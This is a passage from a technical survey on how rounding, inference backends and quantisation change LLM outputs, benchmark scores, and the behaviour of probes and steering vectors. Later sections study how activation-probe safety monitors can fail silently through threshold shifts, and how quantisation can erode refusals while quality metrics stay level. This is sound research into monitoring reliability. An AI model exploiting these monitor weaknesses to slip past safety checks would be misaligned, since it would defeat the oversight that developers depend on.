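The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so the table also gives the logit margin in the first run:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{\,z_a - z_b}, \qquad z_{\text{know}} - z_{\text{have}} = \ln\frac{49.75}{43.91} \approx 0.125$$

In the second run, the margin is zero to three decimal places. The gaps between the other four tokens are almost the same in both runs, so apparently only the logit of "know" moved relative to the rest, by 0.125. Neighbouring bf16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in that logit would explain the change.

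When two tokens tie exactly for the highest logit, the backend determines which one is chosen. PyTorch, the library that Hugging Face Transformers runs on, takes the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. Pape and colleagues found that the backend LMDeploy runs a parallel search whose result depends on timing.

After the split, one run continues a text that ends in "know" and the other a text that ends in "have". Their hidden states now differ because their inputs differ, so switching both hosts to exact arithmetic at this point wouldn't make the texts match again.

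A flip has more chances to occur in a long answer. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, two runs match after $n$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^n$. At one flip per thousand tokens, 61% of 500-token answers would match, but only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would. Real flips cluster at near-ties, so these figures are only a rough guide. Reasoning models are especially likely to diverge between runs because they write long chains of thought before they answer. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens in such models often have nearly equal probabilities.

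### A second discrete choice in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models can magnify a rounding difference before any token changes. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the last expert selected and the first one left out have almost the same score, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. The layer then uses different weights, and its output can change by far more than the original rounding difference.

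In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Zhu (2026) examined a related source of differences, the order in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds up expert outputs. The model sends each token to six experts, whose outputs can be added in 720 orders. Zhu ran the model on a CPU with greedy decoding and changed only this order, at one token in layer 5. The selected experts, their outputs and everything computed earlier stayed the same.

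In the main version of the experiment, Zhu rounded each expert's output and each partial sum to bf16. The 720 orders of adding the outputs produced 360 different hidden states, the most possible, because swapping the first two outputs doesn't change the sum.

One prompt was a Chinese sentence meaning "A friend called yesterday". The 360 hidden states led to only six different eight-token continuations. For 202 of the states, the continuation said the friend's company was laying people off, for 113 it said the company was hiring, and for 45 it mentioned neither. Zhu extended ten of these runs to 64 tokens, five about layoffs and five about hiring, and all stayed on their subject. Each gave the same tokens when repeated, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the split.

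Zhu then tried 50 prompts and, for each, used the order that changed the hidden state most. The text diverged within 8 tokens for 12 prompts, within 16 tokens for 24, and within 32 tokens for 36.

These counts show what can happen, not how often it does. Zhu tried every order, while a real server may use only one or a few. The experiment also rounded more coarsely than the model's own code, which rounds each expert's output to bf16 but adds the outputs in fp32. When Zhu used the model's own rounding and shuffled the order in every layer, none of 192 runs changed, probably because bf16 numbers have so few digits that fp32 can usually add six of them exactly.

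More precision alone did not help. When Zhu also kept the experts' outputs in fp32, 115 of 192 shuffled runs gave different tokens from a run in the standard order.

Zhu also traced one run with shuffled orders and bf16 rounding in every layer. For the prompt "why the sheep", the sum in layer 2 changed slightly, and the router in layer 3 then replaced one of its six experts. The next four tokens matched the normal run, but the fifth changed "not in the fold" to "not in the pen". Zhu did not repeat the run with the original experts forced, so the swap may not have caused the new word.

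A difference can persist while two runs produce several identical tokens because it stays in the cached attention data. Zhu tested this on one of the layer-5 orders by adding the difference in cached data to a normal run. That run then matched the altered one exactly in hidden states, experts and text for all seven tokens tested. Two hosts can therefore produce the same text for a while even though their internal states already differ enough to make the text diverge later.

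### Batch size, GPU count and number format

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such flips change test scores when the backend stays the same. They ran four models in each number format with greedy decoding on their twelve vLLM hosts. The next table gives standard deviations across the hosts on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. For answer length, it gives the average of the standard deviations for each problem. The first two models are reasoning models.

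| Model | Accuracy, bf16 | fp16 | fp32 | Answer length in tokens, bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

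These are standard deviations, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is larger. If twelve scores have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, that gap must be at least 17.5 points. Each problem is worth 3.33 points, so the gap was at least 20 points, or six problems.

Some of the variation in length may come from answers that repeat themselves until they reach the 32,768-token limit. Pape and colleagues note that greedy decoding can cause repetition in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

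The spread is much smaller on MATH500, a larger test with 500 problems, where the bf16 standard deviations ranged from 0.8 to 1.6 points. Yet more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged at some point in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. Most changes in the text therefore either did not affect whether the final answer was correct or cancelled out in the average.

In further tests on the same model, token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. They also varied slightly more on A100 GPUs than on L40S GPUs.

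Researchers often randomly sample several answers to each question and report the average accuracy, which can also vary between hosts. Yuan and colleagues found that this average had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.7 points across six bf16 hosts with 16 answers per AIME problem, and 0.2 to 0.9 points with 64. They attribute most of this variation to limited precision.

Ordinary sampling noise could produce spreads just as large. The standard deviation of an average score can be as high as 2.3 points with 480 independent right-or-wrong answers, and 1.1 points with 1,920. Numerical differences seem to act like a new random seed, because they make the same seed produce a different sample. If so, taking more samples reduces this variation along with other sampling noise. At 64 answers per problem, fp32 no longer had a consistent advantage, and one model's standard deviation was higher in fp32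 (0.74 points) than in bf16 (0.37 points).

### Why conclusions can survive when the text changes

In October 2026, a replication on two types of GPU found that most outputs changed but the conclusions did not. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied how prompts, token limits and other settings around a model affect its scores. They ran a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned on the biology of ageing, first on an RTX 5090 and then on an RTX PRO 6000. Both runs used the same requests and software, with greedy decoding and vLLM in batch-invariant mode.

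The tokens differed between the GPUs in about 58% of calls, but accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in every setting on all three benchmarks. Xu and Chen rechecked nine of the study's preregistered conclusions, including one about whether turning off the model's chain of thought improved its accuracy, and all nine held. Two of the 54 confidence intervals for a difference between the GPUs excluded zero, which is about what chance would produce at the 95% level.

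The recheck covered one model, two GPUs of the same architecture and nine of the 19 main conclusions for that model. It doesn't show that conclusions always survive a change of GPU, but simple statistics explain why they often should. Suppose a change of host alters whether the answer is correct on a share $f$ of $N$ questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The score then typically moves by

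$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

Another comparison in the same paper fits this formula. Xu and Chen ran the untuned Qwen3-1.7B on 799 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, once on each type of GPU. The model chose a different answer on about 20% of the questions and switched between right and wrong on 7.8%. The formula predicts a typical accuracy change of 1.0 point, and the actual change was 0.8 points, from 38.4% to 39.2%. Xu and Chen did not confirm that the GPU caused the changes, but a different model run twice on the same type of GPU chose the same answers to all 799 questions.

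If a quarter of a model's answers on a 30-problem test such as AIME'24 switched between right and wrong, its score would typically shift by 9 percentage points. Rounding can therefore change how models rank on a small test while barely affecting scores on a large one.

The formula applies only when about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If a setting or a fault mostly turns right answers into wrong ones, the changes don't cancel, and adding more questions doesn't help.

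### Hidden defaults in inference backends

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape et al., May 2026) shows how large the effect of such settings can be. Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with the reference implementation in Transformers. All six ran the same five models in fp16 on one H100 GPU, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. They formatted the prompts themselves so that no backend would apply its own template, and repeated every configuration with twelve seeds.

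The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (science), GSM8K (school mathematics), SimpleQA Verified (facts) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The table gives the gap in points between the highest and lowest scores among the six implementations.

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.08 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 10.24 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
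| Qwen3 30B | 5.30 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.59 | 16.60 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The DeepSeek model had the largest gap, 16.6 points, scoring 78.47% in Transformers and 61.87% in Ollama. The two backends gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions. On GPQA, the model's answers were also more than 9,000 tokens shorter on average in Ollama.

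Pape and colleagues traced much of this gap to two defaults in Ollama. The first adds an extra start token to the prompt, even when the user asks Ollama not to change it. Removing the token raised GSM8K accuracy by 7.35 points for the DeepSeek model and 8.34 points for Llama 3.1 8B. LMDeploy also added a start token for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the model's score by 4.70 points.

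The second default is a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The usual method divides a positive logit by the penalty, so a logit of 22 falls to 20. That drop of 2 is 16 times the rounding step that separated "know" from "have". Solutions to math problems have to repeat numbers and symbols, so the penalty can seriously hurt their accuracy. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67.

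The researchers report each correction separately. Adding both gains to the DeepSeek model's score in Ollama would give 80.9%, which is higher than its score in Transformers, so the effects probably overlap.

With the defaults corrected, scores barely differ between backends on GSM8K but still differ by several points on GPQA. Excluding Ollama and removing LMDeploy's extra token leaves the DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores between 78.24% and 78.47%. Its GPQA scores differ by 4.55 points with Ollama excluded. Qwen3 4B's GPQA scores differ by 4.08 points, even though its template doesn't use a start token and turning off Ollama's penalty left its score unchanged.

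GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so these gaps amount to eight or nine questions. If any two backends differed in correctness on a tenth of the questions, the formula would give a typical difference of 2.2 points between their scores. The best and worst of six backends would then be about 4 points apart. Numerical differences that favour no particular backend would typically produce gaps of this size.

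Tests of individual optimisations point the same way, because they had no consistent direction:

- Prefix caching reuses computation from earlier prompts. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp.
- CUDA graphs let a GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations. Turning them off moved GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points.
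- Making LMDeploy break ties in the same way as PyTorch lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points and had little or no effect elsewhere.

Even when a total score stayed the same, some individual answers changed. Pape and colleagues also compared the backends layer by layer and found no single layer responsible. Small differences accumulated until they changed a token. All these tests used fp16, so numerical effects could be larger in bf16.

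The gaps persisted with random sampling and on a different GPU, where the largest reached 17.2 points. No backend was best for every combination of model and benchmark. Transformers had the best average rank but was the only top scorer in just seven of the 20 combinations. Changing the backend usually did not change the ranking of the models, because most of their scores were far apart. On GPQA, however, Qwen3 4B scored 2.5 points higher than the DeepSeek model in Transformers and 0.5 points lower in LMDeploy.

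On the safety benchmark JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content, Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently, but the attack success rate for the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between backends. A safety test run in Transformers may therefore not reflect how the same model behaves on a production server. The experiments on causes covered only GSM8K and GPQA, so it isn't clear whether hidden defaults or numerical differences caused the 8.9-point variation.

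### Telling rounding from faults

Many differences between backends are plain bugs. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, which degrade the output without a crash or warning. They attributed 19.4% of the problems to numerical precision alone. The rest came from faults in the serving framework, the model code or the kernels. The sample includes only problems that users noticed and developers resolved, so these shares don't show how common each type is. Users are probably less likely to report a harmless rounding difference than a broken answer.

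One bug in vLLM limited every layer of Gemma 3 to a window of recent tokens, when only five out of every six layers should have been limited. Accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell by nearly 30%. In one arithmetic problem, Transformers correctly gave the cost of a food order as $29, while vLLM gave $100 after fluent but wrong working. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that developers took three months to find the cause.

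To separate bugs from rounding, Gu and colleagues measure how far each component's output is from an fp32 reference. They then compare this error with the error that low precision causes in the reference implementation itself:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R\rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R\rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $X_T$ is the low-precision output of the backend under test, $X_R$ is the reference's low-precision output, and $Y_R$ is the reference's fp32 output. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the backend only rounds differently, its error should be about as large as the reference's, and $R$ should be close to 1.

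For correct components, the 99th percentile of $R$ was at most 1.41 in both bf16 and an 8-bit format. In the nine bugs used for this test, the faulty components had values from 3.13 to 1,094. However, both distances are Euclidean, so a spike could hide a fault in the ordinary channels.

Ekka, the tool built on this ratio, uses a language model to match up the components of two backends, then looks for the first place where $R$ rises and stays high. The researchers tested it on 17 real bugs, including a normalisation with the wrong dimensions in Llama 4, weights that SGLang loaded without quantising them, and an output layer that SGLang failed to load on one of two GPUs. Three of the 17 involved number formats: a running sum in bf16 that accumulated error, a wrong data type, and an overflow in a 4-bit kernel. Ekka found the faulty component on the first attempt in 80% of trials, at about $30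 per bug.

Rounding can also trigger a bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. Two were unrelated to rounding. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. The other, on Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

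The third bug began with mismatched precision. Claude computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler for the TPU chips converted some operations to fp32. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate compiler bug. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and for certain models.

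Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more operations to fp32. Its evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were too noisy. The company said it would use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the servers that handle real requests.

### What evaluations should report and repeat

Published evaluations often omit the information needed to investigate such differences. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open models to generate text. Of the 2,257 papers that provided no code, only 36% named the backend. Of the 5,638 GitHub repositories that contained code, 1,778 did not specify the software environment.

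They recommend that researchers report different details depending on how much of the system they control:

| How the model runs | What to report |
|---|---|
| On the researchers' own machines | Backend and version, exact model files, number format, hardware, decoding settings, prompt template and optimisations |
| Through a hosted service | Provider, exact model name, date, all request settings and any version identifier that the service returns |
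| Through a router that forwards requests to several providers | Router version and rules, the provider and model used for each request, and any retries |

A batch size also belongs in the report, along with the number of GPUs, since Yuan and colleagues found that both affect the output.

Repeating a greedy test on the same host reveals little. In the comparison by Pape and colleagues, most backends' scores on GPQA and GSM8K did not change across all twelve seeds, even when scores differed between backends. Repeating a test with the same software can also reproduce the software's faults. Xu and Chen deliberately added defects to their evaluation software, and in 9 of 20 cases a replication on new questions confirmed the distorted result.

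Xu and Chen had encountered this problem in an earlier experiment, in which the software accidentally sent the model the correct answers. Replicating the experiment didn't reveal the error, but comparing the number of prompt tokens with the number in the intended prompt did. The same check would catch an extra start token like Ollama's. Researchers should verify the exact tokens sent and the decoding settings before they look for numerical causes.

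Repeating a test on a different inference backend is more informative than repeating it on the same one. Pape and colleagues suggest running both a reference implementation and a fast backend where possible, and reporting the difference between their results. An effect smaller than that difference may be an artefact of the backend.

For a single host, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per question and reporting the mean accuracy, average length and error bars. If only one greedy run is possible, they recommend fp32. They also propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 but computes in fp32. It uses 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in their test.

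Results for individual questions can help distinguish rounding differences from a hidden setting or a fault. Suppose that two hosts differ in correctness on 75 questions. If only the first host is right on 40 of them and only the second on the other 35, rounding is a plausible explanation. If the split is 70 to 5, a hidden setting or a fault is much more likely. The same count works for safety tests, with refusals in place of correct answers, but these tests are often small. On 100 prompts, if a tenth of the outcomes changed in random directions, the measured refusal rate would typically move by about 3 points.

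## How differences between hosts affect probes, steering and other readings of hidden states

When two hosts run the same unquantised model on the same text, a probe nearly always classifies the text the same way on both. Most of the disagreements measured so far arose because the hosts had generated different text. The effects of quantisation are harder to judge, because a probe can still rank examples correctly even when its threshold no longer works or the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

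### Built on one host, used on another

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a hidden state, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the channels plus a bias, $w^\top h + b$, and flags the input when the result passes a threshold. Developers use probes as monitors because running one on hidden states the model already produces takes far less compute than running a second model to check the text.

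To steer a model, the host replaces its hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Usually, $v$ is the difference between the model's average hidden states on two sets of texts, such as toxic and harmless comments.

Developers build probes and steering vectors from the hidden states of one host, typically one that runs the model unquantised with a fixed batch size. The production server may then run the model in 4 bits, with batches that vary with incoming requests.

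If the second host's hidden state differs from the first's by $e$, the probe's score changes by $w^\top e$. The probe's classification changes only if the score crosses the threshold, so examples close to the threshold are most at risk. Similarly, a model's choice of next token is most at risk when the logit margin is small.

### Probes across batch sizes and number formats

Khatri tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in fp32, bf16 and fp16. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and text messages as spam or ordinary. Each probe read one of four depths, either at the last prompt token or at the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. Khatri trained 768 probes at a batch size of 4, a third of them logistic regressions and the rest small neural networks, then tested each on the other batch sizes and formats. Gemma in fp16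 is missing because its hidden states overflow in that format.

At the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons. But individual predictions can change even when accuracy doesn't, so Khatri also took the final-layer probes trained in fp32, applied each to the hidden states from two runs, and counted the examples on which its prediction changed.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all texts | Where the tokens matched | Where the text diverged | Average change in accuracy |
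|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the prompt, where both runs had identical text, 0.076% of verdicts changed. By the 20th generated token the rate was 2.76%, nine times the average change in accuracy. Accuracy changed less because the changes in verdicts nearly cancelled out, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other.

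Texts that diverged made up about a fifth of the total but produced about 96% of the changed verdicts at the 20th token. The rise down that column is partly due to how Khatri grouped the texts. A text counts as diverged in every row if its tokens differed at any of the four recorded positions, but only a third of these texts had diverged by the 5th token. Dividing 3.75% by a third gives about 11%, so the share of changed verdicts seems to be roughly steady once the text differs.

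At the 20th token, the probes were right about 88% of the time. If their errors on the two texts were unrelated, their readings would disagree on about 21% of examples. They disagreed on only 12.87%, so the errors were partly shared. The probes were also no less accurate on diverged text than on matching text.

Hidden states moved about eight times as far in bf16 as in fp16, and verdicts changed about eight times as often. Changing only the batch size altered 0.143% of prompt verdicts in bf16 and 0.018% in fp16. This is expected if scores are spread evenly near the threshold, because noise eight times as large then changes the verdict on eight times as many examples. In fp32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

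The same bf16 batch change altered 2.1% of first generated tokens, about 15 times the rate for the probes' prompt verdicts. The top two tokens in the model's whole vocabulary often have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical difference can change which ranks first, whereas the two classes a probe separates usually lie well apart.

Methods that compare a hidden state with its nearest neighbours are more sensitive to differences between hosts than these probes are. In Khatri's bf16 runs, changing the batch size barely changed the overall arrangement of hidden states at the prompt, but the sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only about 95%. By the 20th generated token, the overlap had fallen to 45%.

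The fp32 versions of the two 8-billion-parameter models didn't fit on the L4 GPU used for everything else, so Khatri ran them on an A100. For those models, the change of GPU confounds any comparison of fp32 with a 16-bit format. The comparisons made on a single GPU support the same conclusions, but Khatri can't isolate the GPU's effect from these results.

The tasks were also easy, with the probes 91% to 99% accurate on spam. A safety monitor usually has to catch rare and ambiguous cases while raising very few false alarms, so more of its decisions may lie near the threshold. Khatri also used only one software environment and small batches. The results are good evidence about batch size and number format, but they don't cover a change of backend, such as from Transformers to vLLM.

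### The noise floor for two estimated directions

Researchers often compare hosts by the cosine similarity of the steering vectors estimated on each. A value such as 0.98 is hard to interpret alone, because two estimates from the same host would also differ if they came from different examples. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates how much difference to expect from sampling alone.

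Suppose a researcher has $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts. In each of the $d$ channels, the hidden states of a class scatter around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two class means are a distance $\delta$ apart. The researcher splits the prompts in half and estimates the direction from each half.

An average over $n/2$ prompts has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ in each channel, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of $4\sigma^2/n$. The errors in the two halves are independent and add nothing, on average, to the dot product of the estimates, which is $\delta^2$. They do make both vectors longer, with an expected squared length of $\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n$. Dividing the first by the second gives

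$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

This is the noise floor, the cosine to expect when the direction hasn't moved. The 4 comes from splitting the sample between the two estimates. It would be 2 if each estimate had its own $n$ prompts per class.

With 512 prompts per class and 4,096 channels, the floor rises from 0.22 when $\rho$ is 3 to 0.97 when $\rho$ is 30. Varshney therefore measured $\rho$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 prompts per class, and found values from 33 to 61 at six depths. These values give floors from 0.978 to 0.994, and the formula matched the measured split-half cosines to within 0.0008.

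Varshney uses this to question a result from Chhabra and Khalili, who reported a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions in full-precision and quantised Llama-2-7B but didn't say how many prompts they used. If $\rho$ is the same as in the smaller Qwen model, the floor would be 0.958 with 100 prompts per class and 0.996 with 1,024. Varshney concludes that the published figure can't count as evidence that quantisation preserved the direction.

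That is a little strict, since a cosine of 0.996 does show that the two estimates are only about 5 degrees apart, though not whether the true direction moved. The cosine can also overstate agreement, because researchers normally use the same prompts at both precisions, so the two estimates share most of their sampling error. When $\kappa$ is small, this shared error makes up most of each estimate, and the two can agree closely even if the true direction has changed.

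### The refusal direction at 8 and 4 bits

Varshney then tested whether quantisation changes the refusal direction, defined here as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. The test used 89 prompts per class and copies of the same Qwen model with simulated 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

The comparison needs a null, the cosine that would result without any rotation. Varshney computes it by splitting the prompts within each quantised model, so that it includes any noise quantisation adds to the estimate. A split-half cosine from the full-precision model would omit that noise, which could then be mistaken for rotation.

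| | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the full-precision direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Split-half cosine within the quantised model | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Split-half cosine within the fp16 model | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |
| Result | No movement detected | Rotation |

The rule is to report a rotation if the first cosine is more than two standard deviations below the second. At INT4 the standard deviation was 0.0052, so the cut-off was 0.9699, and the measured cosine was below it. The two split-half cosines are nearly equal, so extra noise in the 4-bit model doesn't explain the gap.

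The rule is deliberately conservative. Splitting the prompts gives the null more sampling error than the comparison it is used to judge, so at INT4 the estimates had to be about 14 degrees apart to count as movement. They were about 15 degrees apart. "No movement detected" at INT8 is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the cosine of 0.9999 means the angle was less than one degree.

A rotation of 15 degrees is modest for steering. A steering vector taken from the full-precision model would still have 96% of its length along the quantised model's own direction, with a perpendicular component of 26%. Whether that component matters depends on what the model uses those other directions for, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. The result also comes from one small model, with simulated quantisation of the weights only.

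### Steering quantised models

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in fp16, INT8 and NF4, a 4-bit format designed for normally distributed weights. They extracted a new steering vector at each precision from the same pairs of texts. Cosine similarity to the fp16 vector ranged from 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and from 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. They conclude that the direction survives quantisation.

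The noise floor makes that conclusion less certain for NF4. Varshney classed a cosine of 0.9647 as a rotation, and that value falls within the NF4 range, which extends down to a cosine equivalent to an angle of 19 degrees. This doesn't prove that the NF4 vectors rotated, because the noise floor depends on the number of text pairs and on how far apart the classes are in each model. A split-half test inside each quantised model would be needed to settle the question.

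The behavioural evidence is more direct. Bhandari and Wade steered three of the models towards a more positive or negative tone and measured how much their accuracy dropped on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They compared the precisions at matched changes in tone, so that a weaker response to steering would not look like a smaller drop in accuracy. The drop was 1.0 point smaller in INT8 than in fp16, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. This interval lies within the 3-point margin they had set in advance for equivalence. For NF4 the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 points larger, which is inconclusive.

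Quantization can change the unsteered model more than it changes the effect of steering. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, NF4 quantization cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same problems from 54.5% to 36.5% with no steering vector applied. The other three models lost at most five percentage points.

These experiments show that quantised models can be steered, but each model received its own vector, so they don't test the common case in which a developer builds the vector at full precision and applies it to a quantised model on a server. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested this case on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, with steering that makes the models' text less toxic.

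Makarov compared the difference of means with a method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The method sorts toxic and non-toxic hidden states into clusters, pairs the clusters, and pushes each token mainly according to the clusters nearest to it, so the push can vary from token to token.

Quantising to NF4 moved the difference of means by about 11% to 13% of its length, while INT8 moved it by 2% to 3%. Even after a 13% shift, the cosine between the original and shifted vectors is at least about 0.99. The clustered map's average push moved about as much. As a baseline, Makarov measured how far that push shifts when the map is refitted at full precision with new random seeds or on 80% of the data. The INT8 shift was no larger than this baseline, while the NF4 shift was two to four times the baseline. But refitting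 on overlapping data understates sampling noise, and Makarov estimates that the NF4 shift was at most 1.5 times what entirely new data would cause.

At the highest strength tested, the best clustered map removed 88% to 92% of the quantised models' toxicity, whether Makarov fitted it at full precision or on the quantised model itself. On NF4, transferring a map from full precision never left significantly more toxicity than refitting it. The 95% intervals still allow for transfer leaving more, by up to 14% of the toxicity that ordinary difference-of-means steering leaves. So the transfer worked in these two small models, though Makarov did not test whether it was equivalent to refitting.

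### Probes hold while refusals and features change

Three studies of quantised models seem to contradict one another. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that quantisation hardly affects probes. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to quantised versions of the models. Duan measured their performance by ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks the examples.

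Across 840 combinations of model, probe, layer, random seed and quantisation method, the median fall in AUC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantisation. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the combinations and never dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning caused much larger losses, of at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined the behaviour of quantised versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of the versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of rounding weights to 4 bits. In seven of those eleven, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while output quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell 68 points while its score on a text-similarity measure of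 quality rose 8.5 points.

The third study, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026), concerns sparse autoencoders. These re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features, out of thousands, that people can often interpret. Duan rounded the model's weights, kept the autoencoder fixed, and correlated each feature's activity before and after rounding on the same tokens. Features with a correlation above 0.9 counted as surviving, those from 0.5 to 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged.

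| Weights of Gemma-2-2B | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| INT7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| INT6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| INT4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

The 7-bit model predicted text better than the original, but nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. None met the study's own definition of damaged, so the title's "feature damage" is too strong for the 7-bit result. The phrase does fit the INT4 result, but perplexity also rises steeply there, so anyone who checked it would see a problem.

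One reason all three sets of results can be true is that they concern different things. Duan's probes classify prompts. Even the one labelled "refusal-compliance" separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that look unsafe, and doesn't predict whether the model will refuse. A quantised model could still represent a request as harmful, and a probe could detect this, even if the later steps that turn that representation into a refusal no longer work.

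AUC can also stay the same when a shift in scores makes a fixed threshold useless. Suppose a monitor flags prompts that score above 2.5, and two harmful prompts score 3 and 4 while two harmless ones score 1 and 2. If quantisation lowers every score by 2, the harmful prompts still rank first and the AUC is still 1, but the monitor no longer flags either of them.

Varshney compared shifting the scores with weakening the signal, using constructed data with 1,200 examples. Shifting all the scores left the AUC at 0.804 but cut accuracy at the original threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Weakening the signal lowered the AUC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. Some quantisers add a constant offset to each channel, so score shifts could happen in practice, but the experiment doesn't show how often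 they do.

Comparing refusal directions has a similar limitation. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction's cosine similarity with the fp16 direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantised version tested, including those that had largely stopped refusing. The cosine doesn't measure how far along the direction the hidden states for harmful prompts lie, or how the rest of the model responds to them.

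Sparse features are more sensitive than probes because many of them are only weakly active, so a small disturbance changes much of their signal. A probe adds up evidence from all the channels to separate two distinct classes. In Gemma-2-2B quantized to 6 bits, only 5% of the features with the lowest peak activity survived, compared with 92% of those with the highest. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can stay level or improve while weak features change.

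The probe study and the refusal study also differed in the models they tested, with only Qwen2.5-7B in both. Its AWQ and GPTQ versions were not among those that lost refusals while keeping their quality. The large drops in refusals were in other models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-2.

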